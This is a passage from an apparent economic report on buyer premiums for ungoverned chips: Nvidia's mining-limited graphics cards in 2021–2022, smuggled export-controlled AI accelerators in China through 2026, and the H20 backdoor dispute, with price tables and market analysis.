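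There is little direct evidence for 2022. On HardForum, a hardware forum, one user found a $100 price gap on the RTX 3060 Ti ($800 against $900) and none on the RTX 3080. Another user, legcramp, agreed about the RTX 3080 but seemed to doubt the RTX 3060 Ti figure, replying with links to StockX prices for that card. The exchange is undated, though its contents place it in early 2022, and it reflects individual users' readings of the listings.

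A pair of different cards gives a dated series. The RTX 3090 had no limiter, and every RTX 3080 Ti had one. In games the RTX 3090 was only about 2% faster, but it mined at 120 MH/s against 77 for the RTX 3080 Ti, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU Prices Dropped Another 9% in the First Half of March*. It also had twice the memory, which is worth something to video editors and researchers. The site's average eBay prices for the two cards were:

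| Period | RTX 3090 (no limiter) | RTX 3080 Ti (limiter) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June 2021 | $3,002 | $2,307 | 30% |
| November 2021 | $2,936 | $1,895 | 55% |
| December 2021 | $2,918 | $1,992 | 46% |
| First half of March 2022 | $2,126 | $1,579 | 35% |
| May 2022 | $1,438 | $1,134 | 27% |
| August 2022 | $957 | $836 | 14% |
| 1–14 September 2022 | $897 | $766 | 17% |

The last two rows cover the final weeks of Ethereum mining, when faster mining added almost nothing to a card's value. In those weeks, buyers were probably paying about 15% more for the RTX 3090's memory and slightly higher speed. If that part of the gap stayed constant, the lack of a limiter was worth about 35% in November 2021, 17% in March 2022 and 10% in May.

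The November figure is well above the 10–20% that Tom's Hardware gave for the other models that month. Part of the difference is that the RTX 3090 had a larger advantage in mining speed over its limited counterpart, 56% instead of 43%. Another part may be that it was the only unlimited Nvidia card still in production, so miners who wanted many matching cards had reason to prefer it. According to both sources, the premium was large in the second half of 2021 and had mostly gone by the following summer.

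### Who set the price

Wilson's paper offers a way to tell who the marginal buyer of a card was. In its model, miners keep buying a card until its price equals everything they expect to earn from it:

C = a × H × E × T

Here C is the card's price, H its hash rate, E the price of Ether, T the time the miner expects to use the card, and a the amount of Ether a unit of hash rate earns. Dividing both sides by H gives C/H = a × E × T. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the card, so every card whose price miners set should cost the same per MH/s. If a card costs more than that, a buyer with another use for it, such as a gamer, must have outbid the miners. Ether's price should then affect only the cards that are cheapest per MH/s.

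Wilson tested this on 90 daily price changes for four unlimited-generation cards, from 3 June to 1 September 2021. The RTX 3080 cost $16.97 per MH/s, the RTX 3060 Ti $17.05, the RTX 3070 $17.85 and the RTX 3090 $19.05. As the model predicts, only the two cards that cost least per MH/s had a link to Ether's price that could be distinguished from chance. A 1% rise in Ether went with a 0.22% rise in the price of the RTX 3080 and a 0.19% rise in that of the RTX 3060 Ti.

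This only partly supports the equation, which implies that a card's price should rise by the full 1%, about five times as much as Wilson found. Ether's movements also accounted for only about 8% of the day-to-day variation in the RTX 3080's price, and 3% for the RTX 3060 Ti. Part of the shortfall arises because a miner also pays for the card's resale value to gamers, which doesn't depend on Ether. Sellers may also take days or weeks to adjust their prices, which a comparison of same-day changes misses.

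Wilson did not separate limited from unlimited cards, but the same calculation works for both. The table uses the paper's hash rates and TechSpot's August prices. For the limited RTX 3080, it uses $1,450, the middle of the price range.

| Card | Price | Hash rate (MH/s) | Price per MH/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti, unlimited | $1,250 | 60 | $20.76 |
| RTX 3060 Ti, LHR at 50% | $850 | 30 | $28.23 |
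| RTX 3060 Ti, LHR at 70% | $850 | 42 | $20.17 |
| RTX 3080, unlimited | $1,800 | 98 | $18.39 |
| RTX 3080, LHR at 50% | $1,450 | 49 | $29.63 |
| RTX 3080, LHR at 70% | $1,450 | 69 | $21.16 |

Miners set the price of the cards without the mining limit, because a gamer gains nothing by paying $1,250 for one when an $850 limited card runs games just as well.

It is harder to tell whether miners or gamers set the prices of the limited cards. With the limiter fully working, these cards cost $28 to $30 per MH/s, and a miner would have done far better with an unlimited card, so gamers must have been setting the price. With the workaround, the limited RTX 3060 Ti was slightly cheaper per MH/s than the unlimited one, so a miner had no reason to avoid it. The limited RTX 3080 still cost about 15% more per MH/s than its unlimited version, which suggests that its marginal buyers were gamers. These differences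 of a dollar or two are weak evidence, though, because TechSpot quoted only rough prices.

Movements in price over the following months give a better answer. Ether was a little above $3,000 in August 2021, peaked at about $4,850 on 10 November and had fallen to around $2,700 by late January. If miners had been setting the price of limited cards, those cards should have followed. TechSpot averaged eBay sales in the same way each month, and TechSpot (2022) carries the series on to January. (The Radeon 5700 XT is an older card from Nvidia's rival AMD, which miners prized, and its prices are for used cards.)

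| Card | Limiter | August 2021 | November 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | None | $2,607 | $3,107 (+19%) | $2,638 (−15%) |
| Radeon 5700 XT | None | $800 | $1,007 (+26%) | $815 (−19%) |
| RTX 3080 Ti | All cards | $1,815 | $1,916 (+6%) | $1,908 (0%) |
| RTX 3080 | Newer cards | $1,643 | $1,584 (−4%) | $1,633 (+3%) |
| RTX 3060 Ti | Newer cards | $952 | $946 (−1%) | $935 (−1%) |

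The prices of the two unlimited cards rose and fell with Ether's, while those of the limited cards barely moved. The averages for the RTX 3080 and 3060 Ti include both limited and unlimited versions, and a growing share of cheaper limited (LHR) cards would have held them down. That cannot explain why the RTX 3080 Ti's price barely moved, since every RTX 3080 Ti had the limiter. Gamers seem to have mostly set the price of limited cards, even after the workaround appeared.

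Some evidence fits less well. AMD's most expensive card, the Radeon 6900 XT, had no limiter, but its average eBay price fell 2% between August and November, though so few AMD cards sold there that their averages are erratic. Wilson's daily data also show no link between the prices of Ether and the RTX 3090, even when the sample is extended to 4 December. Daily noise can easily hide a rise spread over three months, but there is still some tension between that rise and the lack of a daily link.

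The Radeon figures are also evidence on whether a limit sends buyers to makers it doesn't cover. AMD's older cards became very expensive, and the 5700 XT sold used for two and a half times its original list price of $400. But it was already selling for almost $900 in June, when plenty of unlimited Nvidia cards were still available, so the limiter cannot account for most of the increase.

### Other reasons for the premium to rise and fall

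Ether's price is the obvious alternative explanation for changes in the premium, because a faster mining card is worth more when mining pays more. This explanation fits the premium's decline after November, but not the decline that the direct comparisons suggest between August and November, when Ether's price rose by more than half.

Ethereum's developers also planned to replace mining with a system that needs hardly any computing power, and in 2021 they were aiming to do so in the first half of 2022. Cards without the mining limit would then lose their advantage, so their price premium should have shrunk as the date approached, even if nothing else changed.

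The size of this effect can be estimated from mining earnings. On 2 September 2021 an RTX 3080 earned $11.75 a day, or about 12 cents per MH/s. An unlimited RTX 3060 Ti mined 18 MH/s faster than a limited one using the workaround, which was worth about $2.17 a day. At that rate the $400 premium would have paid for itself in about 184 days, well before the planned end of mining. Tom's Hardware calculated that by late January 2022 a card of about 60 MH/s was making less than $2 a day, so the extra speed was worth roughly 60 cents a day. That comes to about $90 over the five months to the end of June, close to the $100 gap that the HardForum user found.

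Miners were therefore paying about what the extra speed would earn them in the time they thought was left, which explains why the premium nearly disappeared in early 2022. Wilson's extended sample also supports this. Over the six months to 4 December 2021, the response of the RTX 3080's price to a 1% rise in Ether fell to 0.15%, and that of the RTX 3060 Ti became too weak to detect. Wilson attributes this to the approaching end of mining and does not consider the limiter as another possible cause.

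A general shortage also raised prices in 2021. TechSpot lists demand from gamers, scarce components, limited factory capacity, shipping delays and tariffs among the causes of that year's high prices. In a poll of the YouTube audience of its partner channel, 41% of respondents blamed component supply and 32% blamed mining. The poll measures only opinion, but by December TechSpot (2021) had concluded that mining had become the main cause and that supply mattered less than before. The shortage mainly raised the prices of the limited and unlimited versions together. In August even the limited RTX 3060 Ti sold for more than twice its $400 list price.

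The price gap could also change if supply changed for only one version. That summer Nvidia shipped more RTX 3060 Ti cards, nearly all limited, which TechSpot saw as a response to a new AMD card. The extra supply would have lowered the price of limited cards and widened the premium on unlimited ones, whose number could no longer grow. This may be why the premium was larger for the RTX 3060 Ti than for the RTX 3080 in August, although the limiter cut mining speed by the same percentage on both.

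The limiter's effect on early prices is hard to isolate because Ether mining had just become less profitable. In the weeks after limited cards reached the shops, eBay prices fell by between 8.5% and 12.6% for the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti, and by 4.4% for the exempt RTX 3090. Prices of AMD cards, which had no mining limit, also fell, by up to 8.1%.

### Whether it helped gamers

In August 2021, TechSpot reported that its sister channel had tested a mining-limited RTX 3080 and found that it performed the same in games as an unlimited one with the same cooler. Gamers could therefore buy the cheaper limited version without losing gaming performance. Some RTX 3060 Ti cards were selling for less than the slower RTX 3060. TechSpot urged Nvidia to ship only limited cards.

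However, the limiter saved gamers less than the $400 price gap on the RTX 3060 Ti suggests. Without it, every card would have been unlimited, and the larger supply would have sold for less than the $1,250 that miners paid for the few unlimited cards left. The fair comparison is with that lower price. Nobody observed it, but it lies somewhere between the prices of the limited and unlimited cards.

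Miners gave a very different account when the magazine PCMag interviewed several of them in January 2022. Notebookcheck's *Crypto miners reveal Nvidia's LHR solution to get GeForce RTX 30 series* summarises the interviews. One miner called the limiter "pointless", and another was mining with about 20 limited cards. NiceHash, a company that serves miners, said the limiter had not discouraged them at all. Most of those quoted had bought limited cards because they could not find anything else at a sensible price. In Mein-MMO's *Nvidia's crypto lock should secure new graphics cards for gamers*, which covers the same interviews, a miner acknowledges that anyone with the choice would take an unlimited card.

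The miners' reasoning holds up at the prices of the time. At the earnings of early September 2021, an unlimited RTX 3080 at $1,800 would have paid for itself in about 153 days, before electricity. A limited one at $1,450 would have taken 176 days with the workaround and 247 days with the limiter fully intact. A miner who expected another ten months of mining could still make money in all three cases. PCMag interviewed only people who were still mining, so its interviews overstate the point by leaving out those who had decided not to buy.

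Both accounts can be true. Many miners bought limited cards and recovered much of the lost mining speed, like the evaders in the worked example who settle for governed chips and a partial bypass. But they still would not pay as much for those cards as for unlimited ones, and gamers benefited from the difference.

Nobody knows how many limited cards went to miners. When Nvidia disclosed that 80% of its shipments had the limiter, TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* took this to mean that most of the cards had reached gamers. That does not follow if miners were also buying limited cards. Nvidia told investors that it had limited visibility into how much mining affected demand. The premium is therefore much better documented than displacement, the share of miners who ended up with cards without the limiter.

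### The end of the limiter

Prices fell as mining faded. In May 2022, 11 of the 21 current models sold on eBay at or below their list prices, according to Tom's Hardware. *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*, also from Tom's Hardware, reports that the RTX 3060 Ti averaged $390 in the first two weeks of September, just under its launch price.

Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. The next month Nvidia released a driver that reportedly removed the limiter, though its release notes did not mention the change. TechPowerUp described an owner whose RTX 3080 Ti, a model always sold with the limit, began mining at 112 MH/s, twice its usual speed. The site presented the removal as part of Nvidia's effort to clear its remaining stock of that generation.

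## Banned Nvidia accelerators in China, 2022–2026

Chinese buyers have paid anywhere from a small markup to several times the American price for Nvidia chips that the United States bars from sale in China. These prices are the closest thing to a record of what buyers trying to evade controls will pay for an AI accelerator. They are an imperfect guide to what buyers would pay to avoid governance features, because a smuggled chip normally has the same hardware as a lawful one, and buyers in China have no governed version to choose instead. The exception is the year from late 2022 to October 2023, when Nvidia lawfully sold capped chips in China while smugglers sold the uncapped originals.

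### What the export rules left on sale

At the end of August 2022 the American government ordered Nvidia to stop selling China its two most advanced chips, the A100 and the new H100. On 7 October the Commerce Department issued a general rule requiring a licence for any chip that reached thresholds for both computing power and link speed, which is how fast a chip exchanges data with the chips around it. The link threshold was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), the same as the A100's speed.

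Nvidia could therefore go on selling in China by slowing the link alone. The A800, which went into production in the third quarter of 2022, has a 400 GB/s link, according to TechSpot. The H800 followed in 2023, also at 400 GB/s, less than half the speed of the H100's link. On ordinary AI work both chips calculate as fast as the originals. Like the mining limiter, the cap affects one kind of work. It matters when many chips train one model together, because they constantly have to swap partial results, but it makes no difference to a chip working alone.

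On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link test and judged chips by their computing power, in total and per unit of chip area. The A800 and H800 now needed licences too, and Nvidia designed a much slower chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits.

| Chip | Link speed | Licence needed for China since |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | August 2022 |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | August 2022 |
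| A800 | 400 GB/s | October 2023 |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | October 2023 |

### Buying ahead of the deadlines

The August 2022 order took effect immediately, so buyers had no time to stock up first. Nvidia told investors that the order put about $400 million of that quarter's sales to China at risk.

Buyers had more warning the next time. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, four of China's largest internet companies, had ordered $1 billion worth of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion worth of chips for 2024. They bought partly because they feared a tighter rule.

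Chinese buyers received only part of what they ordered. The October 2023 rule was due to take effect after 30 days, but six days after publishing it, the US government told Nvidia that the part on data-centre chips applied immediately. According to the Wall Street Journal, Nvidia had already delivered its 2023 orders, but about $5 billion of orders for 2024 were in doubt. To stockpile before a ban, buyers need finished chips as well as advance notice, and in 2023 Nvidia could not make chips fast enough.

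### Reported prices

Almost every grey-market figure comes from traders who talked to reporters. In 2023 Reuters found vendors selling A100s in a Shenzhen electronics tower, and Pan and Deng quote another seller in *Tech war*. Later figures are for whole servers, normally with eight chips. PC Gamer repeats the price the Financial Times found in July 2025 for servers with Nvidia's B200. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) report for Reuters on the B300, a more powerful Blackwell chip that began shipping in September 2025, and James cites a Financial Times report on the same chip.

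The most detailed source for autumn 2026 is *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) give prices for November, and *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) relays a December price from the South China Morning Post.

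The table converts yuan at 6.83 to the dollar, the rate Reuters used in April 2026. Rows from June 2026 onward compare B300 prices with an American price of $550,000, except Ferreira's row, which uses the ratio in that report.

| Date | Goods | Price in China | American or usual price | Premium | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | One A100 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 100% | Reuters: two vendors with small numbers |
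| 2023 | One A100 | $17,709 | $10,000 | 77% | Pan and Deng: one vendor |
| July 2025 | B200 server | $489,000 | About $326,000 | 50% | PC Gamer: second-hand account of a newspaper investigation |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | 4m yuan ($586,000) | $500,000 | 17% | Pan and colleagues: anonymous sources, looking back |
| April 2026 | B300 server | 7m yuan ($1.0m) | $550,000 | 86% | Pan and colleagues: four anonymous sources |
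| June 2026 | B300 server | Over 8m yuan ($1.2m) | $550,000 | Over 110% | James: second-hand, from chip traders |
| September 2026 | B300 server | Over 15m yuan ($2.2m) | $550,000 | About 300% | 财经杂志: brokers' quotes |
| 10 October 2026 | B300 server | Over 17m yuan ($2.5m) | $550,000 | About 350% | 财经杂志: brokers' quotes |
| 9 November 2026 | B300 server | $2.8m | $550,000 | About 400% | Downing: a single headline figure |
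| 26 November 2026 | B300 server | Up to $3.4m | A fifth to a sixth of that | 400–500% | Ferreira: the top of a range |
| 3 December 2026 | B300 server | $3m | $550,000 | About 450% | 方: a quote for a server that resellers said was out of stock |

The autumn figures are the least reliable, because some of the highest quotes may be for servers that nobody could deliver. Caijing followed a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August after hearing that 1,000 servers were available there. The broker found forty or fifty people outside a hotel where an owner was supposedly staying, and all of them were other middlemen. One seller would sell one server only if the buyer also ordered eight more for later delivery. After two months the broker had not completed a sale.

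The American price is uncertain too. James gives nearly $400,000 for Nvidia's own version of the B300 server, which would put the June premium at about 190%. List prices can also understate what American buyers pay during a shortage. If the B300 server's price had risen 58% above its launch price, as the smaller B200's did, an American buyer would have paid about $870,000. The December quote would then be three and a half times the American price instead of five and a half.

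Prices of older and less powerful chips also rose. The RTX 6000 Pro, a Blackwell workstation card, went from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000 by June, according to James. Published prices for H100 and H200 servers are scarcer, though both chips are traded. One of the brokers in Caijing's report counted at least eight H100 servers and more than ten H200 servers in three Hong Kong warehouses in September.

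### Why the premium rose and fell

In 2023, demand had surged after the launch of ChatGPT, and few smuggled chips had reached China. According to TechSpot, the buyers ranged from startups to universities. They wanted small numbers of chips, which vendors could supply at double the usual price.

A year later, with the A100 ban two years old, the shortage had eased so much that the chips were cheaper to rent in China than in America. Chinese data centres were charging about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, against about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, citing the Financial Times. Rents also depend on power, staff and competition, so this does not prove that the chips themselves sold at a discount. Resellers were also supplying newer chips. Reuters reported in 2024, in *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super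 Micro, Dell servers*, that Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained chips covered by the 2023 rule. The purchases appeared in tenders, which are better evidence than a vendor's claim to have stock, although a reseller could have imported the servers before the rule took effect.

By late 2025 a B300 server cost about 17% more in China than in America, a premium of roughly $86,000. That premium had to cover transport, the risk of seizure and the sellers' profit. By the reasoning of the worked example, a premium this low suggests that smugglers could bring in a large number of servers.

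The price then nearly doubled in a few months. Washington had tightened enforcement at the end of 2025, and in March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a large maker of Nvidia servers. Taiwan and Malaysia opened investigations of their own. Pan and colleagues' sources attributed the scarcity to the crackdown, and also to uncertainty over the H200, which both governments had approved but which had not yet reached China. (Small lawful shipments of Nvidia chips began only in September, according to Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*.)

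Demand rose at the same time. Three Chinese AI developers reported that use of their models had grown as much as six- or sevenfold between December and early spring. The price of a B300 server rose 75% in China but only 10% in the United States over the same period, so a worldwide shortage explains little of the Chinese increase. But these figures don't show how much of it came from the crackdown and how much from growing demand in China.

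Enforcement is a weaker explanation for the rise from 8 million yuan in June to 17 million in October. Caijing found that restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners had joined the trade, many with little idea of what they were selling. When middlemen quote to one another, one server can generate many offers, which makes supply and demand look larger than they are.

### How many chips, and the court cases

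Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged smuggling to be fairly small in late 2023 but expected it to grow. In 2025 the center estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. For comparison, the four internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for 2023.

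Dollar estimates rest on better records but cover only part of the trade. Wu and Olcott (2025) used dozens of sales contracts and company filings for their Financial Times article, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, and found that at least $1 billion worth of processors had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls in April 2025. If all of it had been B200 servers at $489,000 each, that would be about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. At that pace, about 65,000 chips would arrive in a year, well within the think tank's range.

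A later Financial Times investigation traced a much larger flow. One Malaysian company declared imports worth $4.6 billion in the year from December 2024, and people familiar with the deals said that a large part went on to China (정, 2026, *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나*). At the US price of a B200 server, $4.6 billion would buy about 14,000 servers with 113,000 chips. That is an upper limit on what this company sent to China, since some of the equipment stayed elsewhere and some may not have been servers. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company's group in 2025.

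The Supermicro case concerns an alleged $2.5 billion scheme, about two and a half times the Financial Times' minimum for a quarter. At the same server price, that would cover around 60,000 chips. The figure may overlap with the other totals, so adding them could count chips twice. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, announced that they had indicted nine people over the export of B300 servers.

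These totals suggest that a large share of the buyers willing to evade export controls could get ungoverned chips until at least late 2025. They aren't enough to calculate displacement, because nobody knows how many would-be buyers rented chips abroad, settled for weaker ones or gave up.

### Separating the parts of the premium

At least four factors affect the premium on a smuggled chip. Scarcity lets sellers charge more than their costs, and the risk of seizure and arrest raises those costs. The lack of warranty and support lowers the price. Buyers will also pay more for a chip without a performance cap, and this is the only factor that resembles a premium for freedom from a governance feature.

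In 2023, the four internet companies' order worked out at about $10,000 per A800, the usual price of an A100, while smuggled A100s sold for $17,700 to $20,000. Buyers could have paid part of the difference for the A100's faster link. A job that only passed data between chips would take one and a half times as long on A800s. Leaving aside the cost of servers and power, nobody who could freely buy A800s at $10,000 should therefore have paid more than about $15,000 for an A100. At least $2,700 of the smuggled chip's premium must have had another cause.

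The faster link was probably worth much less than $5,000. If a chip spends, for illustration, a fifth of its time passing data, a job takes 10% longer on A800s, which makes an A100 worth about $11,000. A buyer who wanted one or two chips for a laboratory would have gained even less from the faster link. Most of the premium therefore probably came from scarcity. The internet companies had ordered tens of thousands of A800s, and a startup may have been unable to get any at $10,000.

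Software further reduced the cap's effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers rewrote much of the code for communication between chips to make up for the slow link. Miners had also used software to recover part of their lost speed. The A800 and the mining-limited cards both suggest that the premium buyers pay for uncapped chips reflects the performance they would still lose to the cap after any workaround.

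The comparison is rough because it compares a bulk order with a few street prices and relies on the A800's price in a single transaction. After October 2023 no lawful equivalent remained. In 2026 the alternatives to a smuggled B300 are a weaker chip, a rented one or none.

The price gap between servers in stock and those promised for later delivery is a more direct measure of risk. On 8 September 2026, a contract that Caijing examined set the price of a B300 server at 10.3 million yuan, with delivery in four to eight weeks. Sellers with servers in stock were asking more than 15 million. Buyers therefore saved about 31% by accepting the risk that the server might never arrive. Assuming that a failed deal cost buyers their whole payment and that prices stayed level, they would break even if nearly one in three deals failed.

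Some of that risk came from the authorities and some from the sellers. If an owner sold the server to someone else, the contract required them to refund the buyer and pay a 30% penalty. One broker said this was too little. If an owner had promised a server for 7 million yuan and the market price rose to 13 million before it arrived, the owner could pay the 2.1 million penalty and still make nearly 4 million more by selling to someone else. The broker also said that servers in stock came onto the market because owners had broken earlier contracts. Buyers can hardly sue, because courts are unlikely to enforce a contract for illicit goods.

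On these figures, the 15 million yuan price of a server in stock has three parts. About 3.8 million is the American price, and about 4.7 million is the premium for a server that had already arrived. Sellers charged the remaining 6.5 million even for servers they had not yet delivered, so it covers both their costs and the profit from scarcity. The split is based on one contract and on asking prices, so only its broad proportions deserve much trust.

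The lack of support is harder to put a price on. Nvidia told Pan and colleagues that it provides no service for diverted systems, and BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025) reports Nvidia's argument that building data centres from smuggled products is inefficient. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but a failed server worth $1 million is a serious loss to an owner without a warranty. Buyers paid the premiums in the table even without support, and would presumably have paid more with it.

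Legal risk also affects who owns the chips. In 2023 Reuters noted that buying or selling them inside China was not illegal. By 2026, according to Pan and colleagues, many Chinese technology companies avoided holding Nvidia hardware on their books because they feared American sanctions. Some rent from smaller firms that take the risk. Caijing describes a privately owned data centre in Guizhou, with H200s, H100s and B300s, that leases all its capacity to a large internet company.

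### Renting abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwell chips in countries such as Malaysia (China Money Network, *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026). This should have limited how much buyers would pay for smuggled servers.

In April the price of a smuggled server still made sense by that standard. Pan and colleagues found companies renting B300 servers for as much as 190,000 yuan a month on one-year contracts. At that rate, a server bought for 7 million yuan would earn back its price in about three years, not counting electricity and other running costs. An American owner who paid $550,000 and charged the same rent would earn it back in about 20 months.

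By October, buying a server in China made less financial sense. According to 方, one B300 rented for $7.72 an hour in the United States that month, so renting eight for a year would have cost about $540,000. The 17 million yuan that sellers were asking for a server would have paid for more than four and a half years at that rate. Anyone who bought at that price must have been unable to rent enough capacity abroad, needed the machine to be in China or expected to sell it for more. Overseas capacity was becoming harder to get. Downing reported on 9 November that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to reserve at least 51% of their overseas rentals for non-Chinese customers.

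The American government then closed much of the route. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule, effective three days later, against giving Chinese companies large amounts of remote computing power. According to 정, the package also required licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers soon offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres that served Chinese customers. Data centres elsewhere in Asia tried to rent their spare capacity to Americans, and rents there dipped.

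Rents in China rose nearly 10% between mid-November and early December, while the American rate fell 7% from its October level, to $7.19. If the two had started out equal, the same chip would have cost about 18% more to rent in China by early December. This gap is far smaller than the gap in server prices. It also includes much less compensation for seizure or a missing warranty than the price of a server does, because the renter does not own the chip.

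The two gaps are hard to reconcile. If Chinese rents matched the American rate in October, they would now be about $8.50 an hour per chip, and a server bought for $3 million would have to run continuously for five years to earn back its price. Electricity, interest and repairs would lengthen the payback period, and newer chips would lower the rent well before it ended. Either Chinese rents have much further to rise, or few buyers are paying $3 million.

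## The H20 dispute and China's turn to domestic chips, 2025–2026

In July 2025 China's internet regulator alleged that an Nvidia chip, the H20, might contain tracking and remote-shutdown functions. By the autumn Nvidia had almost stopped selling the chip in China. This is the closest case to a governed AI chip losing its customers. But nobody has shown publicly that the H20 had either function, so the case is evidence only of how suspicion of such functions affects demand. The Chinese government also told companies not to buy the chip, which makes it hard to tell what the companies themselves feared.

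### The chip and the demand for it

Nvidia launched the H20, its slowed-down chip for China, in 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. It calculates at about 15% of the H100's speed, but it has more memory (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster. A language model has to read through its stored parameters to produce each token, so memory often limits its speed more than calculation does. The H20 was therefore weak at training large models but good at running them (inference).

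Nvidia told investors that it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth because Washington began requiring a licence for the chip that month, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. Chinese demand was therefore running at $7 billion to $8 billion a quarter, though some of that was probably stockpiling by companies that had already lost access to the A800 and H800.

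Washington reversed the ban in July. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), a critical essay on American AI policy, credits the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, who argued that America is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if China has none of them. Nvidia prepared for large orders. Reuters reported that the company had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock and had just ordered 300,000 more from its manufacturer, TSMC.

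### The summons and Nvidia's denial

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 and told it to explain the H20's "backdoor safety risks", according to Fortune (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its owner's control. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking and location functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) takes the first point as a reference to the Chip Security Act.

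Neither ground is evidence about the H20. A bill that Congress has not passed does not alter a chip already on sale, and Nvidia may know how to build a tracker without having put one in the H20. Caixin Global (2025) summarised the regulator as saying that built-in technologies give the H20 a backdoor vulnerability, which is a stronger claim than the translated statement makes.

Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. David Reber Jr., its chief security officer, soon expanded on the denial in a company post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. PC Gamer's *'There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor,' says Nvidia* links the post to the summons and to American politicians' demands for trackers. Reber's statement that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" was addressed to Washington as much as Beijing.

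Reber's main argument was that a control wired into every chip creates a single point of failure. Nvidia's chips run medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as AI data centres, and an attacker who learned to trigger a kill switch could disable any of them. Governments and companies worked to remove the Spectre and Meltdown flaws after researchers found them in ordinary processors, and Reber saw no reason to treat a deliberate weakness differently. He also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the American government, as proof that such access undermines users' confidence. He answered the comparison with remote wiping on phones by saying that the phone's owner controls that feature and can leave it off.

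Reber's argument is strong against remote kill switches but weaker against location verification, which he barely discussed and which does not let anyone shut a chip down. He also endorsed monitoring software that customers knowingly agree to use. Nvidia now stretches that principle by requiring some foreign cloud customers to run its Fleet Intelligence software, because they know about the tracking but have little choice.

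A denial could not settle the matter, because a company that had hidden a tracker would deny it too. Like the seller in Akerlof's used-car market, Nvidia knows what is in its product and the buyer does not. Outsiders would struggle to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors lacks a secret function. A government can easily raise a suspicion that the supplier has no quick way to dispel.

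### The missing orders

According to an essay in Phenomenal World, Chinese officials told developers not to buy H20s and encouraged them to use domestic chips and older hardware. The essay attributes this guidance to a remark by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, rather than to the alleged backdoor. Lutnick had told CNBC that Washington wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". A few weeks later, by the same account, the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. If the ban was that broad, it did not hold, because Nvidia accelerators continued to reach China in large numbers in 2026.

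Nvidia's reports to investors show how far sales fell:

| Quarter ended | Sales to China |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s, with another $2.5 billion blocked by Washington |
| July 2025 | No H20s |
| October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the same generation, which includes the H200 |

The zero for July 2025 reflects the American ban. The October 2025 figure is more informative, because by then Washington was allowing sales and Nvidia had plenty of stock. Speaking to investors, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. She did not mention customers' fear of tracking. Nvidia was campaigning against mandatory features at the time, so it had a strong incentive to blame them for the missing orders if its customers had done so.

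Refusing the H20 did China relatively little harm in 2025. Phenomenal World describes new Chinese data centres as partly idle that year, with operators renting out computing power at barely profitable rates. A year later Chinese AI companies were short of chips, and the same policy was doing much more harm.

### The H200 in 2026

The H200 is far more powerful than the H20 and can train large models as well as run them. President Trump said in late 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 Washington began considering applications one by one. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China had to enter the United States first, where they faced a 25% tariff. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba,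 Tencent and ByteDance.

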